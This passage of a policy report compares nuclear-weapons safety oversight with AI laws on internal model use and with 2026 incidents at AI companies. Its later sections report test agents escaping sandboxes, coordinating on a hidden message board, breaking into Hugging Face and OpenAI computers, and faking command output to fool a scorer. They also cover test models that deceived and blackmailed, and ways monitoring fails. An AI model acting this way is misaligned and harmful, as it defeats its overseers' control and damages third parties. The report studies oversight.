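James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of the department's cleanup office sent the managers of the department's sites a memorandum dated one day before NNSA paused the tester review. The memorandum, which the board attached to its April letter, is the department's fullest defence of its position. McConnell and Sosson argued that the board only advises, while the president and the secretary are responsible for the plants and much else. They wrote that the board's staff had at times sought access beyond what the law allows. The staff were not entitled to see draft standards or internal deliberations, they said, and Congress had excluded the safety of atomic weapons from the board's functions. They told managers to hold any request they suspected went too far and send it to headquarters and its lawyers.

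The law gives the board access to whatever "the Board considers necessary", which is difficult to reconcile with letting a site manager decide. The memorandum is right that the board can't give orders and doesn't oversee weapon design, but it leaves out the statute's next sentence, which gives the board any weapons information it needs for its own work. Officials have a legitimate interest in discussing drafts frankly, but Congress had already addressed that interest by forbidding the board to publish such material. That ban would be pointless if the department could withhold all of it. GAO had read the law the same way in 2020.

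The memorandum soon changed how sites behaved. DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026) says that on 16 April staff from the board and its inspector general met the lawyer for NNSA's Nevada office about a "recent trend" of refusals under the memorandum. The board's lawyer had written to the department's lawyers in March to set out the legal objections, but had received no reply by the end of April.

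Wright had not answered the board's April letter by 10 July, six weeks after the deadline. The department did not immediately respond when Exchange Monitor, a trade newsletter, asked about the July letter (*DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*, 2026). The dispute had not been resolved by 23 November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on the refusals at the Nevada site.

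The public lost access as well. The board used to post its inspectors' weekly and monthly reports online. Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* quotes a notice that the board had stopped while it worked with the department on a "document sensitivity review". The reports were the most regular outside account of what happened at the plants, though some of their contents may well be sensitive. The suspension came as the board was telling Congress that it had less access than before.

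It is too early to say whether any of this has made the plants more dangerous. SRS Watch's *DOE’s Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026) quotes the Seattle Times as saying that weapons production was speeding up while the department relaxed some safety standards, including radiation exposure limits. SRS Watch, which campaigns on the Savannah River Site, later reported that a fire at the site's national laboratory on 28 October had released radioactive material, and that the board had warned about fire suppression there. No evidence shows that a full board would have prevented the fire, but it could have turned its warning into a formal recommendation.

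### Project Velocity

The department was also rewriting the standards that the board exists to review. It stopped circulating draft directives through its established system, which had let its own safety experts and the board comment on them. In May 2026 it added expiry dates to several of its regulations. The board complained in July that there were large numbers of draft safety directives and regulations it had not seen. On 13 August the department announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 directives for its laboratories, weapons plants and other sites, and cancelled four more.

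The department says the old directives contained outdated and duplicated requirements that took scientists away from their work. According to *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives* (Edwards, 2026), the department reviewed them with laboratory leaders and other experts, and drew on more than 30 years of recommendations from GAO, Congress, the National Academies and others. The department says the sites will be able to work faster without compromising established safety and security protocols. The new approach judges contractors more by their results and less by whether they followed each procedure.

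There is a reasonable case for cutting directives, because unneeded ones cost money to obey, and the safety rules for recombinant DNA also became looser as experience accumulated. But results are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, as the Savannah River reactors had shown. The department also says it consulted laboratory leaders, who run the sites that the directives restrain.

On 20 November Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the two subcommittees that fund the department, asked its acting inspector general to investigate. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they wrote that the changes weaken safety protections and end standardised reporting of accidents and injuries. They asked whether contractors drafted any of the new wording, what risk analysis the department did beforehand, whether federal officials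 can still supervise contractors properly, and how the changes would affect costs to taxpayers. They requested a briefing within 30 days.

The loss of standard reports may matter most. If each site records accidents in its own way, neither headquarters nor an auditor can easily compare them or notice a recurring fault. Kaptur and Murray are political opponents of the administration, and an investigation might find that the department prepared the revisions carefully. With only one member, the board could not hold a public hearing on the revisions or send the secretary a formal recommendation about them, as it could have in earlier years.

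### Test reactors without a civilian licence

Since 2025 the exemption from licensing has also been spreading to private companies that want to build reactors. Executive Order 14301, which President Trump signed that May, lets a company seek the department's authorisation for a test reactor instead of an NRC licence. This has some logic, because the department and its forerunners have run experimental reactors in Idaho for decades, and a developer needs test data before it can show a licensing agency that a new design is safe.

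But Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, found that the department had also overhauled a set of safety directives to speed up these new reactors, and had at first shared them only with the companies it was supposed to regulate. The new directives cut requirements for security and environmental protection. The department published the directives a month after the American broadcaster NPR revealed that they existed.

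The legal basis is also open to argument. The 1974 law that created the NRC lets it license some of the department's own reactors, including those meant to demonstrate that a design is suitable for commercial use. Nuclear News' *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Democrats on a House committee asked Wright whether the new projects were demonstration reactors, how many of the department's employees were working at the NRC on loan, and to whom those employees reported. If a company later applies for a commercial licence, the NRC is supposed to conduct a second, independent review of the design, which will be less convincing if the department's employees are involved.

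These American companies gain an exemption by working under the department, whereas Aldermaston in Britain lost its exemption when a private operator arrived. Even with five members, the Safety Board normally couldn't oversee a company's test reactor, because its statute covers only national security facilities and certain waste stores. The department would oversee the reactor's nuclear safety, although it is also trying to get the reactor built quickly.

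## AI laws written around release, 2025 and 2026

The European Union, California and New York wrote the first laws aimed at the most capable AI systems, and all three took their present form in 2025 and 2026. Each can apply to a model that a company uses only internally, but requires much more of the company once it offers the model to someone else.

### The 2025 case for watching internal use

In April 2025 Stix and colleagues argued that AI companies would use their most advanced systems internally first, and might never release some of them. AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable workers. A system that can do part of their job helps the company build a better system, so Stix and colleagues expected companies to offer outsiders less as this advantage grew.

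The evidence for this prediction was modest at the time. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) noted that Google's engineers had a coding assistant, trained on company data, that nobody outside the company could use. OpenAI had a model that reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition and would not release it for months. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in 2026 partly confirmed the prediction, though the company said it limited the release because of the model's hacking skill.

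Stix and colleagues described two dangers. The first was a "scheming" system, which secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A company might unknowingly use such a system for AI research, or even in place of its safety researchers, and the system could gain access to computers and influence over later models before anyone noticed. The second was that AI would speed up its own improvement inside one company, which might then gather, unseen by outsiders, enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions.

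Some experimental evidence supports the concern about scheming. AI Frontiers cites tests by Anthropic in which all 16 leading models deceived people, and even used blackmail, when this helped them reach their goals. The argument about power is based on companies' incentives, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that the public knew little about internal use.

AI Frontiers named theft as another risk. A rival government that wants the newest technology has to steal a model before its release, and protection against the best state hackers costs more than any one company is likely to pay. But AI Frontiers approved of the months companies spend testing models before release, and a law that made internal use too burdensome might lead companies to test less.

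The American laws address scheming and theft but barely address concentrated power. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A company's gradual gain in influence over several years would not meet this definition.

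Stix and colleagues also reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts and found that most used the word "deploy" loosely enough to include internal use. Within a year, California and New York had defined the word to exclude internal use.

### Europe's single-market law

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is partly a trade law. Its first article lists improving how the internal market works among its purposes, alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, relies on Article 114 of the EU treaty, which gives the EU power to harmonise market rules. Lawmakers using that power tend to regulate things as they enter the market.

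Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text of the Act, which distinguishes a general-purpose AI model from an AI system, a working tool that may be built on such a model. The Act applies to a company that places an AI system on the EU market or puts it into service, which includes supplying it for "own use in the Union". For models, the Act lists only placing on the market, meaning the first commercial supply in the EU.

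The Act can apply to an internal coding assistant because the assistant is a system that its developer uses. But the detailed requirements for systems mostly cover high-risk uses, and writing code is unlikely to be one. The duties that suit frontier AI, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risk", apply to models rather than to systems.

Kwon and Casper argue from recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, that the Act covers most models used internally for real work. The recital treats a company's own model as placed on the market if the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and staff usually need a model connected to tools and company computers. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to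 the relevant duties, which supports Kwon and Casper's reading for the most capable models. However, a recital only helps courts interpret the articles and cannot create a duty by itself.

The Act also excludes some research and development:

- Article 2(6) excludes models and systems made and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this covers models built for safety experiments, for example, but not the use of AI to speed up commercial development.
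- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Kwon and Casper argue that this describes work before any deployment, so a system already in use would not qualify.
- The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

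A company's best argument comes from the definition. The exclusion might apply indefinitely to a model that the company uses only to develop other models and never sells. The counterargument is that using the model this way already counts as placing it on the market, but that again depends on recital 97. The European Commission's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI may help settle the question.

Location may matter just as much, because "own use" counts only if it happens in the EU. An American company whose staff use a model only in California may have no obligations under the Act unless the system's output is used in the EU.

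For models that the Act does cover, a Code of Practice approved in 2025 sets out how companies that sign it should comply. According to Kwon and Casper, signatories must assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before release, but they choose their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. Signatories must also report serious incidents, such as a major cybersecurity breach, even if they never release the model.

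The regulator receives a general description of the company's safety processes. It gets a detailed report on a model only when the company places it on the market, so Kwon and Casper conclude that it would not get one for an internal model. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their reading of recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due for internal models too.

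The Commission can check more than either American state can. It can request further documents, and since August 2026 it can also evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the duties on models took effect a year before Article 101, which contains these fines. Restricting market access puts little pressure on a company that isn't selling the model.

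### California's confidential summaries

California passed its law after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for a policy framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the new bill, calls it "very light-touch". Legislators had narrowed it further in response to opponents. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of internal models and asked for confidential summaries instead.

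Independent audits were also dropped. In an earlier analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had explained that annual audits would not start until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report, including a summary of its risk assessments, by the time it "deploys" a model, meaning makes it available to a third party. It does not have to publish this report for a model that stays inside the company.

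Other duties do cover internal use. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also explain how the company protects unreleased models from theft and how it reviews its risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally".

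Every three months, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. Only officials who need the summaries may read them, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow, and stealing a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. No physical harm is required if a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. This provision closely fits the danger of a scheming internal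 system, but the company has to notice the deception and judge how serious it is.

Whistleblowers are the state's main independent source of information. The law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them every month on any investigation. Other employees, such as engineers who use the model all day, may well see a problem first, but they have only the protection that California already gave employees who report violations of law.

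The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a large developer withholds a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. Unlike self-regulation, this makes the company's promises enforceable. But the state doesn't decide whether the promises are good enough, whereas Britain's nuclear regulator does decide this for the warhead contractor's procedures.

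### New York's stronger law and its replacement

New York's legislature initially went much further and came close to treating internal use as release. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), passed that June, defined "deploy" as using a model or making it available to others, with exceptions for training, developing or evaluating it. A large developer could not deploy a model if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The office could also ask a court to order the company to comply, which offered a way to stop prohibited internal use.

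Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it. A commentary from the law firm DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The replacement, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier text and adopts most of California's, including its definition of "deploy". It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 companies have no duties under it.

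The RAISE Act still differs from California's law in several ways:

- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident, not 15 days.
- A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must agree before a company sends its internal-use summaries less often than every three months.
- The office can pass those summaries to other government bodies. California's law expressly allows this only for incident reports and whistleblowers' reports.
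- A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs.
- The office can write rules, and may consider requiring further reports.
- The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation.
- The act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

The disclosure statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts. It is a registration rather than a licence, because the act gives the office no grounds for refusing it. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is negligible for a business with $500 million in revenue. The office's power to make rules may matter more, because it could let the office ask for more information about internal models without new legislation.

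DWT warned in April 2026 that both state laws could be prime targets under an executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

### How real the three gaps are

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found three gaps in how these laws treat internal use: their scope is unclear, assessments happen at fixed points even though the systems keep changing, and regulators can't know which systems exist.

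The laws' scope is unclear, though the state laws are clearer than critics suggest. Critics fault both states for not defining "extensive" internal use, but the word appears only in the provision about reviewing assessments before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively. The duties to manage the risks of internal use and to send summaries have no such limit, so a company can't escape them by arguing that its use was light. It might still argue that its staff were developing the model and not using it, because neither state defines "internal use" either.

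The computing threshold is a more obvious gap in the state laws. They don't cover a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however capable it is, and developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. By January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The uncertainty is more basic in Europe, where the Act may not cover an internal model at all.

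Internal models can also change substantially between assessments. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools in February. By March the model may be much more capable, although no single change seemed important. Both states require developers to explain how they decide when a modified model needs new disclosures, but the laws tie this requirement to the transparency reports for released models. For internal models, that leaves the quarterly summaries, which cover "any assessment" the company has made, and neither law specifies how often it must make one.

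The EU's Code of Practice handles change better, because giving a model new tools or more computing power can trigger a new evaluation. But the company decides whether the change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety case, and it could treat each of many small changes as unimportant.

The most serious gap in the state laws is how little information they give officials. New York's register will identify the companies, but few businesses can train a model on this scale, so they were already fairly easy to identify. Officials will still have no list of internal models and won't see the evidence behind the summaries. Neither state law lets them enter a company, question its staff or demand test results. An attorney general who sues can obtain documents through the court, but first needs a reason to suspect a violation. The Safety Board, by contrast, has a right to see records and can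 subpoena witnesses, although it cannot give orders.

Legislators had some reasons for caution. Kwon and Casper note that internal use is hard to separate from development, so a strict rule could burden ordinary experiments, while a loose one would be easy to avoid. Companies also worry that officials might leak their trade secrets. Kwon and Casper answer that regulators of banks, drugs and nuclear plants already handle confidential information. This seems right as a matter of law, though a state office would also need staff who could understand the information it received.

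### Six months of writing training code

Suppose an AI company has just over $500 million in annual revenue and offices in San Francisco, New York and Paris. It trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. From 1 January to 30 June 2027, engineers in all three offices use the model to write the code that trains its successor. The company then retires the model without releasing it.

| Stage | California | New York | European Union, if the Act covers the model and the company signed the Code |
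|---|---|---|---|
| Before use begins | Publish a safety framework that covers internal use, and follow it | The same, and file a disclosure statement | Adopt a safety framework and assess systemic risk |
| During the six months | Send two summaries of any risk assessments, or follow another reasonable schedule | Send two summaries, unless the office agrees to another schedule | Reassess if the model's capabilities or tools change materially |
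| The model deceives the company to avoid monitoring | Report within 15 days if this shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Report within 72 hours on the same condition | Report if it leads to a serious incident, such as a major cybersecurity breach |
| The company retires the model | Nothing further | Nothing further | Nothing further |

EU law could apply because the engineers in Paris use the model within the Union. The company could still argue that the model was only a development tool and was never placed on the market. If all the engineers worked in California, New York's law would probably not apply either, since it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

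None of the three laws would require the company to get permission or outside testing before its staff used the model. The frameworks required by the state laws must address the use of outside assessors, but the California committee's analysis describes this as a duty to explain "whether and how" a developer assesses its risks. A San Francisco resident could read the framework without learning that this model existed.

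If the company assessed the model's risks but sent neither state its two summaries, it could owe up to $2 million in California and $4 million in New York. The combined maximum of $6 million is a little under 1.2 per cent of the company's annual revenue, and would be a much smaller share of the largest developers' revenue.

New York's original law would probably have treated the case differently, because it seems to have counted using one model to build another as deployment. Its exception for development covered work on "the frontier model" itself, while its exception for evaluation also included "other frontier models". On that reading, the company would have needed safeguards against unreasonable risk before it started, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop it.

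When the company releases the successor, both states will require a transparency report summarizing the successor's risks, but the company won't have to disclose in it that an unreleased model wrote the training code.

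## Incidents and outside reviews inside AI companies, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had never released the model behind most of the attack and didn't intend to, so legal duties that begin with release could not have applied to it. Hugging Face was the first to announce an intrusion. Outsiders also know about the attack from OpenAI's own account and from three investigators whom OpenAI invited in.

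### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May, when the company was training several research models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. The agents worked in sandboxes, or isolated virtual computers, and many were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. But they could install software packages through a shared service. On 12 May one agent used that service to leave other agents a note asking for a missing file. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet through the same service.

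An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. The leaders who ran the company's security response in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They were dealing with an outage the agents had caused by overloading the service. Staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had a new message board running on the rebuilt service.

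In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up on a task, and many looked for ways to cheat.

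METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, more than to steal answers. They had worked out within hours how to generate the answers, but they had inferred from the published paper about the test that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

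The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One handed out about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Others refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning. METR also found that at least 96 of about 1,300 agent transcripts contained faked output, where an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. These were small trials of a method for fooling the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

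That detail could matter because California requires developers to report models that deceive them. The agents plainly got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that faking records for an automated scorer counts as deceiving the developer.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI did not know during the attack that its agents were responsible. From 13 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's network, and on 19 July they took control of a cluster of its research computers. A security alert that day started the investigation that led OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, there would have been no outside victim to announce the intrusion.

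OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of models in many of its large training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT. OpenAI calculated both figures itself after studying the incident closely, but they still suggest that customers had a much safer setup than the one OpenAI used in its own tests.

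### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed to answer seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions the agents had, and whether the agents hid what they were doing. OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the test itself had contributed.

The agreement barred the investigators from assessing OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The period under review officially began on 26 June, but nearly all their evidence dated from 7 to 13 July. The review therefore left out the warnings in May and the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster.

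Within those limits, OpenAI was generous. It provided transcripts that it said were unredacted, made nine researchers available, and gave the investigators about $400,000 of free model use. METR took no payment. On the first visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied transcripts from almost every agent on the board, which led them to revise their report significantly. METR needed another invitation to get the fuller set, which an investigator with the Safety Board's subpoena power could have demanded.

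The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Many transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had carried out about 5 per cent of the activity under investigation. METR found that Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis. METR also could not completely rule out that agents had altered some of the records.

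OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public one. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR also disclosed that, while drafting, its investigators had worried that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. This affected some of their judgement calls, though they stood by their findings. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have had much less reason to worry about this, because their access would not depend on an invitation.

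Commenters on the forum LessWrong criticized the terms of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* more harshly than they criticized the investigators. One wrote that nobody in any other industry would have called the report independent, and wanted companies to give outsiders the access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. Another defended OpenAI, pointing out that it had let the investigators return twice.

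### Anthropic's fourth incident

Anthropic also had incidents, and discovered one of them because it was preparing records for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In the tests, which an outside partner had built, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

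Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff assembling material to share with METR found relevant transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic seems to have wanted to find these incidents, and it told the organisations affected. But its first search failed, and it noticed only because it was preparing to show the material to someone else. GAO's audits of the weapons complex sometimes worked similarly, by making people look again at records they already had.

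METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The independent investigations would look for the motives behind an agent's behaviour and how training had produced them. The seven questions agreed with OpenAI did not cover this.

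### The lawsuit and the European inquiries

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had already called the incident a "warning shot" and said it should never have happened, which is not an admission that it was foreseeable. The observations in late May are likely to matter to that question, and the state can use the court to seek evidence about them that METR's agreement had put off limits. But like the prosecutors at Rocky Flats, the state could act only after the damage had occurred.

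Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. According to The Next Web, the Commission had asked both companies by mid-October how they test and contain their models. The Next Web also reported that some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for research covers such testing.

Those lawyers have a better argument here than they would for a coding assistant that staff use every day. OpenAI describes the main model as a research model it never intended for production, and the agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already available to the public. The exemption might also depend on whether OpenAI used the main model for anything besides research and testing. One of METR's seven questions concerned this, and OpenAI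 removed some of the context about how it had trained and used the model, citing intellectual property. The Commission can ask for the missing information, but the companies may reply that the exemption leaves it no authority to ask.

### Reviewing a model that nobody outside could use

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it gives outside reviewers a fuller private version. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research, which covered the risk from AI taking over AI development. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published an updated review alongside the original so that readers could compare the two.

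Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable was "Model 2", which Anthropic used only internally and judged slightly better overall than Mythos 5. The report's longest argument is about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. It then argues that its monitoring and other controls would probably limit the damage if one of these claims were wrong. This part of the report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

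Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's November assessment dealt with how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The two assessments had very different terms.

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Only the internal version of the Risk Report | Eleven weeks, about 15 interviews and extensive internal data, but not free access to systems or unreleased models |
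| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| What METR could not establish | That the models were not misaligned, or that the report's methods would detect a higher risk | How far the speed-up extends beyond well-specified tasks, and exactly how much of it AI caused |

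In October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. METR based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. That reasoning becomes weaker as models become more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Anthropic removed nothing from METR's review, but it had left some examples out of the public version of its own report. After reading those examples, METR told readers that it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which they could not have worked out for themselves. However, METR had not inspected the monitoring and relied on Anthropic's description of it.

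METR and OpenAI say that METR tested how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and reported gaps in October, and that OpenAI widened its monitoring. METR's site lists the work among its published research.

### Twice as fast, with most of the evidence missing

For the November assessment, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staffing and internal AI use.

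METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers brought the figure down to 1.4. METR said this difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less finely tuned to such tests than its rivals' are.

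Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

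The evidence that Anthropic removed might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. But other experts can't interpret the evidence themselves, so they have to rely on METR's interpretation. News coverage simplified the matter further. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened by reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than one about well-specified tasks.

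METR's access was most useful for comparing Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets the two versions of the August report side by side. Anthropic publicly acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the company had passed a factor of two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

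The public sentence was defensible, but it reassured readers more than the private version would have. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI-driven research. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current models. METR could not compel this disclosure, and the filing doesn't prove that METR's review prompted it.

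### Evaluators who can be sent home

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

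SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison. Gyges argued that METR had too few people and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR had over it. Gyges also doubted METR's independence. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those companies' staff. Gyges wrote that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to give up the audit.

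The point about authority is hard to answer, since a bank can't remove its supervisors when it dislikes their findings. The structural criticism of METR's independence is fair, but METR's record doesn't suggest that it has been lenient. In 2026 it publicly faulted two of Anthropic's risk reports while depending on the company for access. Social ties may also be hard to avoid, because few people outside the companies have the expertise. The Safety Board had a similar problem with engineers who had spent years in the naval reactors programme, but its members had fixed terms and a statutory right to see records.

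### Delays that the companies chose

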